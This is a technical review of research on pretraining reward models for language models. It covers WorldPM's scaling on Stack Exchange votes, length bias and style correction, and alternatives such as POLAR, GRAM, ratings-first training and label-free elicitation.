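Differences in knowledge are a likely reason for the split by size on the objective tests. One of the six tests is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Votes can teach a model to prefer correct answers, but a 1.5B model that can't tell which answer is correct can't apply that preference. The researchers describe the split as emergence, an ability that appears only in larger models. The experiment used only three sizes, with a tenfold gap between the upper two, so it can't show at what size the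 ability appears or whether it appears suddenly. Some of the test sets are also closer to the training data than the researchers suggest, since three of the six cover code or mathematics and most Stack Exchange posts come from Stack Overflow and the mathematics board.

Safety results were mixed and are reported in an appendix rather than the main text. The models got better at handling truly harmful requests and then leveled off. Late in training, they got worse on harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, leveled off for the 7B and rose for the 72B.

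### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

About four fifths of the way through the 72B run, at roughly 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped abruptly, and the gradients spiked and then settled. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences.

One drop is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper shows it only for the 72B run and does not report a second run to see whether it recurs at the same place. A simpler explanation would be a change in the data, such as easier pairs after that point. A second run with the data shuffled differently would test this.

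The fine-tuning results also provide little evidence that the drop matters. The team fine-tuned from versions of the 72B model saved at 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Substantial gains had already appeared at 5 million, long before the drop. Scores on the objective tests kept rising with more data, but scores on the other tests fluctuated too much to show a clear jump between 10 and 15 million.

### Why the models learned to like long answers first

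The flat results on subjective tests led the researchers to look at style. They considered answer length and three kinds of Markdown formatting: lists, headers and bold text. To see how far a model relied on length, they compared two yes-or-no facts about each pair, whether the model chose the first answer and whether the first answer was longer. The phi coefficient measures how closely the two go together:

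$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ counts pairs where both facts hold, $n_{00}$ pairs where neither does, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ pairs where only one does. The terms under the root are row and column totals. Suppose the first answer is longer in 50 of 100 pairs and the second is longer in the other 50, and the model picks the longer answer 35 times in each group. Then $\phi = (35 \times 35 - 15 \times 15)/2500 = 0.4$. If voters picked the longer answer 30 times in each group, their $\phi$ would be 0.2, and the model would favor longer answers more strongly than the voters do.

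On held-out forum pairs, voters somewhat preferred longer answers, but the models preferred them more strongly. The models relied less on length as the data and the model grew, though still more than voters did. Formatting showed the same pattern more weakly.

The researchers then split the held-out pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. Very early in training, the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer was preferred, but only 57% when the shorter one was. Accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs then hardly changed, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

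The Bradley-Terry loss explains much of this. A model quickly learns to prefer the longer answer because that simple rule gets most pairs right. The pairs it still gets wrong are mostly those where voters preferred the shorter answer, and these now produce the largest updates. A weaker preference for length alone would raise accuracy on these pairs but lower it on the others. Accuracy on the others held steady, so the model must have learned something besides length that separates good answers from bad ones.

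A developer who stops early with a small forum dataset gets a reward model that has learned the length rule but little of what corrects it. A policy trained on that reward model would quickly learn to write longer answers.

### Correcting test scores for style

If voters in a test set like long answers and a reward model has stopped favoring them, the test marks the model down. To separate the two, the researchers adapted a method from Chatbot Arena and replaced the score difference between two answers with

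$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

where $D$ is the difference between the reward model's scores and $Z$ contains the relative differences in length and formatting. An answer of 300 tokens against one of 100, for example, has a raw length difference of $(300-100)/(300+100) = 0.5$. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the labels as well as possible with the Bradley-Terry loss, so $\beta$ absorbs the annotators' taste in style.

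With this correction, the 72B model beat the 7B on Arena votes and trained annotators' choices, but not quite on GPT-4's choices. The correction changed little on the annotators' pairs, which come from HelpSteer2 and had strict quality control. The curves still did not improve with more pretraining data, so style can explain part of the gap between model sizes but not this lack of progress, which the researchers leave as an open question.

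They suspect that people's tastes conflict with forum votes in other, unmeasured ways. They also show a few cases where Arena voters were wrong, though hand-picked cases can't show how common such errors are. In one, voters preferred a false proof that if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, then $a+c$ divides $b+d$. The reward model scored the answer with a counterexample higher (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13).

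Best-of-N tests gave similar results. The team had Qwen2.5 7B Instruct write 256 answers per prompt, used reward models from different points in pretraining to choose among them, and graded the choices on Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, which use language models as judges. The chosen answers got shorter as pretraining went on. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to look for concise answers, and scores there improved until about 10 million pairs. Alpaca Eval's judge is only instructed to pick the best answer from a human point of view, and the 72B model's score there peaked at 0.6 million.

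### Fine-tuning on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs

The experiment that matters most for choosing a starting checkpoint compares reward models fine-tuned with and without the forum stage. The team fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs, labelled by its helpfulness ratings), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and a collection from RLHFlow (about 800,000). Each run lasted at least two passes over the data, and the team kept the version with the lowest validation loss. This table averages the 18 style-corrected accuracy scores that the paper reports for each reward model.

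| Reward model | Fine-tuning pairs | Without forum pretraining | With forum pretraining | Tests that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 3 of 18 |
| 7B | 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 4 of 18 |
| 7B | 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 1 of 18 |
| 72B | 7,000 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 1 of 18 |
| 72B | 100,000 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 5 of 18 |
| 72B | 800,000 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 7 of 18 |

For the 72B model, the gain shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.4 and then 0.3 as the fine-tuning set grows. Anthropic likewise found a smaller gain with 5,000 pairs than with 500. The 7B model's gain is also largest with 7,000 pairs, but it doesn't shrink further between 100,000 and 800,000. The datasets also differ in quality and content, so size may not be the only cause.

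The table also suggests that forum pretraining reduces the number of labeled pairs a reward model needs. A 72B model with forum pretraining and 7,000 pairs averaged 81.3, better than one trained on 100,000 pairs without it. At 7B, 7,000 pairs after forum pretraining did about as well as 800,000 without it. A small team could therefore collect far fewer labeled pairs, if the result holds for its own data.

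The averages hide large differences between skills. These are the 72B model's scores on seven of the 18 tests, before and after adding the forum stage.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench code | 60.75 → 69.30 | 67.32 → 70.18 | 72.15 → 73.46 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 72.78 → 77.69 | 73.72 → 77.79 | 87.81 → 86.20 |
| PPE mathematics (MATH) | 69.94 → 77.17 | 72.77 → 78.16 | 79.36 → 83.01 |
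| OffsetBias (polished wrong answers) | 83.14 → 89.76 | 87.29 → 88.05 | 87.89 → 87.47 |
| PPE human votes | 64.76 → 66.68 | 65.12 → 66.94 | 68.14 → 68.93 |
| RewardBench safety | 92.03 → 93.51 | 93.45 → 93.51 | 92.09 → 92.03 |
| RMB harmlessness | 69.42 → 70.34 | 69.57 → 68.43 | 60.47 → 59.96 |

Code and mathematics gained the most, as expected from the pretraining results. At 800,000 pairs, one mathematics test score rose by 3.7 points and the other fell by 1.6. Safety scores barely changed. *WorldPM* reports relative percentages, so its 14% gain on RM-Bench code is the 8.6-point gain in the first row.

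Fine-tuning can also undo some of what the forum stage taught. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on OffsetBias and on RM-Bench's chat pairs with planted errors. The fine-tuned 72B versions scored between 79% and 85% on the chat pairs. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning easily disturbs simple features and pulls the result toward whatever the new dataset teaches.

None of these results include repeated runs or error bars. On a different benchmark, Malik and colleagues found differences of about one point between reward models trained with the same settings. The 3.3-point average gain is well above that, but the 0.3-point gain at 800,000 pairs may be noise.

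The corrected scores may understate the benefit of the forum stage, because the style correction subtracts a reward model's length bias before grading it. On OffsetBias, a 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 had a corrected score of 78.9 without the forum stage and 86.6 with it. Without the correction, the same models scored 63.8 and 82.4. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, the uncorrected scores were 51.9 without the forum stage and 65.1 with it. Reinforcement learning uses the raw score, length bias included, so the uncorrected numbers are probably the better guide for training a policy.

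### Ranked pairs and the starting checkpoint

Askell and colleagues found that binarization (scoring one answer with a GOOD and a BAD label) worked better than ranked pairs. *WorldPM* says it keeps their "binary preference modeling approach", but its method section describes two replies to the same post and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with no labels in front of the text. The published example code also scores a plain conversation. "Binary" here most likely means only that each comparison has two answers. If so, the large experiment used the form of pretraining that did worse in 2021, and nobody knows whether binarized pairs would have done better at this scale.

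The paper gives the starting checkpoint only as Qwen2.5, which could mean the base model or the chat version. A mirrored copy of the model card for the published *WorldPM-72B* weights lists the parent as Qwen2.5-72B, the base model. This matters because Ahrabian's and Malik's groups both found that post-trained checkpoints make more accurate reward models than base models do. If the comparison reward models in *WorldPM* also started from base models, its gains show that pretraining on forum votes improves on a base checkpoint, but not that a developer who could start from a chat model should go through the forum stage.

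*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, compared reward models initialized from WorldPM and from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The WorldPM version was ahead early in training, but the Instruct version caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.15 against 94.08. So the forum stage seems to have sped up early training without improving the final score.

The most relevant outside evidence is thin. RewardBench scores in the mid-90s leave little room to tell good reward models apart, and Liu and colleagues found that gains beyond a score of 80 often don't carry over to newer benchmarks. A comparison on code, mathematics and OffsetBias, where WorldPM's gains were largest, would be more informative, especially with a small fine-tuning set.

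Other groups have mostly used the finished WorldPM model as a baseline. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* compares against the version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback and describes it as state of the art. That comparison measures the quality of the whole model but doesn't isolate the effect of the forum stage. Liu and colleagues argue that adding more preference pairs isn't enough and that careful curation matters more. Their evidence is a set of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs, a competing approach at a similar scale. Nobody has compared the two approaches from the same checkpoint.

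### Training a policy against WorldPM

The researchers also tested whether forum pretraining leads to a better policy. They fine-tuned two 72B reward models on Alibaba's in-house preference data, one with forum pretraining and one without, and used GRPO to train Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B against each. The first five tests in the table are in-house tests modeled on Arena Hard.

| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain |
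|---|---|---|---|
| In-house mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 | 2.31 |
| In-house code | 56.63 | 64.51 | 7.88 |
| In-house open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 | 1.10 |
| In-house creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 | 4.55 |
| In-house instruction following | 61.19 | 66.22 | 5.03 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 | 2.07 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 | 0.06 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.90 | 91.04 | 0.14 |

According to the paper's abstract, the in-house gains were 4% to 8%. If those percentages mean points, the range covers only three of the five tests. Mathematics gained 2.3 points and open questions 1.1, and the average gain over all five was 4.2. The relative gains range from 1.6% to 13.9%. The policy improved on every test, but "1 to 8 points" would have been a fairer summary.

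This result matters more than the accuracy tables because Malik and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model often fails to produce a better policy. The scale of the scores can't explain the improvement, since GRPO subtracts the average score of each group of answers and divides by their spread. The better policy must have come from how the WorldPM-based reward model ordered and spaced the answers within each group.

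Still, this result comes from one pair of training runs with no repeats. The paper doesn't give the size of the in-house dataset, so there's no way to relate this gain to the shrinking gains in the fine-tuning experiments. The in-house tests are private, so nobody outside Alibaba can check them. The gains on the three public tests were much smaller, perhaps because the policy already scored around 90 on two of them.

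### Where the researchers think reward models still matter

Developers can now check mathematics and code with rules, check facts by retrieving documents, and compare an answer with a reference when one exists. *WorldPM* therefore describes learned reward models as indispensable mainly in matters of taste and judgment, where nobody can write an accurate rule.

That fits poorly with their own scaling results. More forum votes helped most on the objective and adversarial tests, and rules can already handle many of the objective ones. The subjective tests, where a reward model is hardest to replace, did not improve. The researchers accept this and say progress on them depends more on better annotation and preference modeling than on more pretraining data.

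The policy experiment's results are somewhat more encouraging, since creative writing and instruction following both improved by about five points. Either forum pretraining teaches something that the subjective benchmarks don't measure, or the in-house judge's preferences happen to match those of Stack Exchange voters.

Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* card makes a broader case for larger-scale preference pretraining. It argues that to predict most votes correctly, a model has to learn what people generally value, much as predicting the next word forces it to learn a language, and that a large enough model can find order in votes that look random. The argument holds only as far as votes depend on the text. A model can't learn what people value from pairs in which a reply won because it appeared first or because its writer was well known, however many it sees. The card recommends fine-tuning on task-specific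 data before use. The researchers also note that 30 billion tokens is small next to the trillions in ordinary pretraining, and that other forums and social media remain unused. But in their comparison, Reddit and unfiltered Quora were much worse than Stack Exchange, and they had already collected as much Stack Exchange data as they could.

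## Pretraining reward models without forum votes

The Qwen team used up the Stack Exchange votes at about 15 million pairs in *WorldPM*, so a larger intermediate stage needs another source of data. Several groups have kept the stage but replaced the votes with text written by language models, people's numerical ratings, or labels that a model itself assigns. Some of these signals do not record which answer is better.

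### Training a model to recognize who wrote an answer

The researchers behind *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, call their method policy discriminative learning, or POLAR. They begin with a known result about reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. If a policy starts at $\pi_{init}$ and maximizes its score minus $\beta$ times its drift, the best policy it can reach is

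$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{init}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{init}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. Apart from that constant, an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the ideal policy is to produce it than the starting policy is. Nobody has the ideal policy, but a developer may have a sample of its output, such as a good reference answer. A POLAR reward model therefore takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and its score estimates the likelihood that the same policy produced both answers.

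Each training example contains two answers from one language model, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one answer to the same prompt from another model, $b_1$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b_1)\right)$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "same author" in place of "preferred". The score that minimizes it is again a log ratio, of how likely the candidate is under the reference's policy to how likely it is under another policy. The match with the formula above is only partial, because the other policy is a random one from a pool and not the policy that a developer will later train.

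The researchers took opening passages from ordinary pretraining text and had language models continue them. They used 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of one InternLM base model. These generated 3.6 trillion tokens, about 120 times as much text as *WorldPM* had. Chat models generated only 1% of it, so most of the data is document continuations rather than answers to users.

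The team trained a 1.8B reward model on 0.94 trillion tokens and a 7B model on all 3.6 trillion, then fine-tuned both on about 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked. The best answer serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

### POLAR's scaling law and preference tests

To see how the method scales, the researchers trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. The validation loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

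$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

The fit is close ($R^2$ = 0.989), but the exponent is small. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 9%, and in a similar fit for training compute, ten times the compute cuts it by about 8%. The law describes how well a model recognizes authorship, and the team did not fit one for accuracy on human preferences. Both finished reward models are larger than any model in the fit. By this formula, the 7B model's loss should be about 6% lower than the 1.8B model's, but the two did about equally well on preference tests.

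For those tests, the team used the top-ranked answer to each question in the RMB benchmark as the reference and checked whether the reward model scored the second-ranked answer above the third. POLAR-7B beat the 72B WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback by 5.8 points on average. POLAR-1.8B averaged 74.0%, compared with 72.4% for Skywork's 27B reward model. It scored 79.8% against Skywork's 54.8% on science and mathematics questions, but slightly lower than Skywork on harmlessness and standard language tasks.

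Without the fine-tuning on human rankings, POLAR-1.8B averaged 66.3%, compared with 65.5% for OpenAI's largest text-embedding model, which only measures how similar the candidate is to the reference. A model trained to recognize authorship therefore predicts human preference only weakly until it is fine-tuned on human rankings.

An example from the researchers shows that resemblance to the reference still affects the score after fine-tuning. The question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference gives the correct answer, 3, in one short sentence. POLAR-7B assigned −1.3 to a reworded short sentence with the right answer, −6.5 to a correct answer that spelled out the word letter by letter, and −9.9 to a short sentence with a wrong answer. The ranking is correct, but writing in a different style from the reference lowered the score by about five points, while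 the gap between the spelled-out answer and the nearest wrong answer was only about three.

### Training policies against POLAR

The researchers trained four chat models with PPO on 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference answer from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. The table gives each policy's average over 20 benchmarks and several random seeds. Few experiments in this field average over several seeds.

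| Policy | Before RL | Skywork 27B | WorldPM 72B, fine-tuned | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B Instruct | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

POLAR-7B produced the best policy in every row. Its advantage over POLAR-1.8B, which the researchers stress as evidence for scaling, is 3.6 points for the Llama policy, 1.9 for the larger Qwen policy and only about half a point for the other two.

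The POLAR models also had the advantage of comparing each answer with a reference from a much stronger model. When the team added the reference to the other reward models' prompts, those models did worse, probably because they had never trained on such input.

In an ablation on the InternLM3 policy, an ordinary 7B reward model, trained on the same human rankings without references or pretraining, raised the policy's average from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding POLAR pretraining raised it to 63.2. Pretraining accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained with the 7B reward model and about 3 of the 6 points gained with the 1.8B model. The 7B version with references but no pretraining did as well as the fine-tuned WorldPM model, so POLAR's lead over WorldPM doesn't show that recognizing authors is a better pretraining task than predicting votes.

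The reward models without pretraining were competitive on the preference tests and fell behind only in reinforcement learning. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of policy quality, and it suggests that preference benchmarks might miss much of the benefit of pretraining.

Fine-tuning the InternLM3 policy directly on the same prompts and reference answers left its average unchanged at 56.4.

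### Learning to write both answers

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretraining stage that takes far fewer resources. Its generative reward model reads a prompt and two answers, then predicts the token A or B for the better one. To score a single answer, the method pairs it with a reference answer and averages the predicted probability that it is better over both orders, which offsets any bias toward the answer that comes first.

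Before any training on preferences, the model learns to write both answers, given only the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pre} = -\log \pi(y_a|x) - \log \pi(y_b|x,y_a)$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on one answer. The second term trains the model to write another answer to the same prompt given the first, which should teach it how answers to a prompt vary. Neither term needs a label. The researchers took 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data, and ignored the labels. They then trained the model to predict A or B on labelled pairs from the same collection.

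In this labelled stage they also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the better answer at 90% instead of 100%. If $d$ is the difference between the model's raw values for the right and wrong tokens, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d) + 0.1\,d$$

which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on confidence. It is lowest at $d = \ln 9$, about 2.2, where the probability is exactly 0.9. Beyond that point, a larger gap between the two tokens makes the loss worse.

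All the reward models in the next table started from Llama 3 Instruct models and trained on the same labelled pairs. The researchers tested performance on familiar data with held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, and generalization with RewardBench.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry loss | 69.3 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| Generative, labels only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
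| Generative, labels and smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 |

At 8B, GRAM gains 11 points over a scalar head, but 5.9 of those come from switching to a generative model. Dropping the unlabelled stage lowered GRAM's RewardBench score by 3.9 points, which is the best estimate of what that stage adds. Keeping the stage but training only on the first answer lowered the score by 1.9 points. About half of the stage's benefit therefore comes from practice at writing answers, and the rest from writing the second answer in view of the first.

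GRAM made these gains starting from chat models, whereas the forum experiments in the 2021 Anthropic paper started from base models, and those in *WorldPM* probably did too. GRAM is therefore better evidence that an extra stage can still help a checkpoint that has finished post-training. Its absolute scores are less impressive. The reward models that Malik and colleagues built from the same 8B checkpoint with both of their datasets scored at least 88.6 on RewardBench, 3.5 points above GRAM. Better labelled data seems to have helped more than the unlabelled stage.

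### How few labels GRAM needs

The researchers next adapted GRAM to OpenAI's summarization data. With 3,000 labelled summary pairs, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. The actual saving in labelled data is smaller, because GRAM had already trained on labelled pairs from Unified-Feedback, which includes summarization data.

In another, cleaner experiment, the team trained each reward model on 5,000 labelled summary pairs and varied only the 100,000 unlabelled pairs used for pretraining.

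| Unlabelled pairs before fine-tuning | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General, with summaries included | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Even unrelated answers helped, and answers to the target task helped most. The size of the gain is less certain because the baseline's 56.5% is close to guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues saw many small-data runs stall at that level, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the baseline failing to train, which a different learning rate could have fixed.

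Wang, Gan and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, starting from a Llama 3.1 8B base model that they had fine-tuned on example answers. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline, the fine-tuned model won 4.6% of comparisons before PPO. It won 8.8% after training against the generative reward model with label smoothing, and 12.6% after training against GRAM. GRAM still led after a correction for answer length, by 11.1% to 7.9%.

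### Labels that the reward model assigns itself

GRAM's unlabelled stage uses no preference data. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training, in which the reward model labels new pairs and then trains on its own labels.

Their reward model writes a justification before it gives its verdict, and few preference datasets include justifications. The team therefore trained a separate model, Qwen3 14B, on 40,500 examples with written human feedback to explain why a given answer had won. This model wrote justifications for a million labelled pairs, and the team trained the first version of the reward model on them. The team then ran three more rounds of training, each with 500,000 unlabelled examples drawn from Stack Exchange without the votes. In each round, the reward model predicted the better answer, the explaining model justified the prediction, and the team trained the reward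 model on the result.

Self-training can reinforce a model's own mistakes. To limit this, the researchers took a majority vote over repeated predictions, discarded low-confidence ones and removed malformed justifications.

The 8B version started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored 85.7 on RM-Bench. A generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2, and one with a scalar head scored 76.0. The 6.5-point gain over the generative baseline comes from justifications, self-training and final fine-tuning on the human-written feedback together, so the part due to unlabelled data is unknown. When the team varied the amount of training data, most of the improvement came by 1.5 million examples. Since a million labelled pairs were available, the later rounds of self-training probably added much less than the labels did.

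### Ratings before comparisons

A much smaller change is to train on people's ratings first and on their comparisons afterward. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) could test this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* because HelpSteer2 has both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators also marked how strong each preference was, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

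The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had made a better reward model than the base version in their early tests. They trained it first to predict the helpfulness rating and then on comparisons. For the control, they trained the Instruct model on comparisons only. For the comparisons, they tried the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a version that requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences, and a scaled version that multiplies each pair's loss by the preference strength. The table gives RewardBench averages.

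| Training | Comparisons only | Ratings, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Loss with a wider required gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Training on ratings first added 1.0 to 1.5 points. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings already scored 93.0, so adding comparisons improved on it by at most 0.7 points. These differences are hard to trust near the top of RewardBench, and some category scores fell even as the overall score rose. With the ordinary loss, training on ratings first raised the safety score from 90.5 to 93.7 but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 95.4.

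The proposed reason for the gain is that a new scalar head gives a high loss at the start of comparison training. Ahrabian and colleagues also found training on ratings more stable. Comparisons still add information that ratings miss. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

### How much preference knowledge a checkpoint already has

A checkpoint may already be able to tell good answers from bad, in which case labels mainly specify which judgment the developer wants. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a base model can perform without labels for the task.

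Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that fit together. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximize

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the base model can predict each label from all the others, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking A better than B and also B better than A. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise $U$. Without the penalty on contradictions, the search on preference pairs almost always ended with the same label on every example.

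When asked directly about pairs from the Alpaca dataset, a Llama 3.1 70B base model did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on labels from the search, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 68.0% of the time. A version fine-tuned on human labels reached 65.5%, but each of its training labels came from a single annotator, so they were noisier than the test labels.

The researchers also trained reward models from the Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet base models, and compared them on RewardBench with reward models trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs with self-made labels beat those trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. The self-labelled models had the advantage of almost ten times as many pairs, though unlabelled pairs cost little. When both kinds were trained on 5,000 pairs,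 the self-labelled model scored slightly higher for Haiku and lower on average for Sonnet. On hard chat and one mathematics test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

The stronger checkpoint therefore gained more from good labels. One possible reason is that Sonnet could learn from human labels some distinctions that the search did not bring out, especially in mathematics.

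The team also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one against each kind of reward model. Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored them about equally on average, though the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Because a reward model did the scoring, the result doesn't show that people would find the two equally good.

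The method can't find a preference that the checkpoint has no basis for inferring. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing. A search using a base model could similarly miss a developer's own rules for an assistant, such as when to refuse or how long an answer should be.

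### Cost, closeness and the risk of a misleading signal

| Method | Extra cost | Source of the text | What the signal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | About 160,000 GPU-hours for the 7B model, plus generating the text | 184 models and checkpoints, mostly continuing documents | Whether one policy wrote both texts |
| GRAM | One pass over 400,000 pairs | Public preference data, labels ignored | The wording of the answers |
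| GRAM-R² | Three rounds over 500,000 examples each, plus a 14B model to write justifications | Stack Exchange, votes ignored | The reward model's own verdicts |
| Ratings first | A human rating for every answer | Language models | Human judgments of helpfulness |
| Label-free elicitation | Repeated relabelling and fine-tuning | Pairs of assistant answers | The labels the base model finds most coherent |

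POLAR needs by far the most compute. Pretraining the 7B model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, roughly as much as 100 of the team's PPO runs on 8B policies, not counting the compute used to generate 3.6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on human rankings took only eight GPU-hours. The researchers argue that POLAR makes up for the compute by needing only 150,000 labelled examples, while other reward models need tens of millions. Their comparison lists 40 million for Skywork's 8B reward model, but they also describe that model as using 80,000 pairs. By the second figure, POLAR used more labelled data than one of its main competitors.

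In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores answers from one policy, which are often similar to each other. None of these stages uses samples from the policy that the reward model will later train. Text written by language models should still be closer to a policy's answers than forum posts are. GRAM's summarization test suggests that being closer helps, since unlabelled summaries improved results more than general answers did. POLAR's pretraining text comes from language models, but nearly all of it continues web documents. Its fine-tuning examples are closer to a policy's answers, although many combine two answers from an existing dataset with a third from a much stronger model.

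The signals also differ in how badly they can mislead a reward model. Ratings carry the least risk because people gave them to judge quality. GRAM's unlabelled stage doesn't mark any answer as better than another, so it can waste compute or teach the style of poor answers, but it can't teach the model to rank them backward. POLAR's signal rewards any clue to authorship, including faults. Some models in its pool fell into repetitive loops, and the researchers shortened these passages but deliberately kept the tendency visible. A reward model can then learn to match one repetitive text with another. The pairs in which Anthropic labelled human-written text as better than model-written text have a similar problem, because a model could do well on them by recognizing the author instead of judging quality.

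POLAR's reward for resembling a reference is useful when the developer chooses a strong reference, but a weak or mistaken one would lead the policy toward its errors. The need for a reference for every training prompt also limits where developers can use POLAR, although its researchers have preliminary results suggesting that a reference from a similar prompt can work instead. Wang, Mu and colleagues left POLAR out of their comparisons because RM-Bench and JudgeBench provide no references. No published experiment compares pretraining on authorship, unlabelled answers and forum votes from the same starting checkpoint with the same human labels.

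## Values that reward models keep from their starting checkpoint

Wen and colleagues showed that a base model can label preference pairs fairly well before it is trained to judge answers. A reward model that starts from such a checkpoint inherits those judgments and may keep some of them after training on preference pairs. Benchmarks compare the accuracy of model families, but two equally accurate reward models could still favor different things. A group based mainly at the University of Oxford looked for such differences by having reward models score single words.

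### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. The researchers give the reward model a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then score every token in the model's vocabulary as the complete answer and sort the tokens by score. The search is feasible because Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, but two-token answers would take about 16 billion runs for Llama.

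The search covers every one-token answer, so the researchers don't have to rely on a sample that may not be typical. They also tried reading the most likely answers directly from finished chat models, but common openers such as "The" and "A" crowded out the informative words.

The search covered ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Three came from the GRM project, including a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed by words like "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model's lowest scores went to slurs and words for violent crime, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of program code.

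The 2025 analysis found mixed evidence on how much of this comes from the starting model. The researchers measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens, then tested which shared traits predicted that similarity. Sharing a model family explained about 27% of the variation when it was the only predictor. When leaderboard rank was added to the regression, rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and model family only 0.05, though including family still improved the fit.

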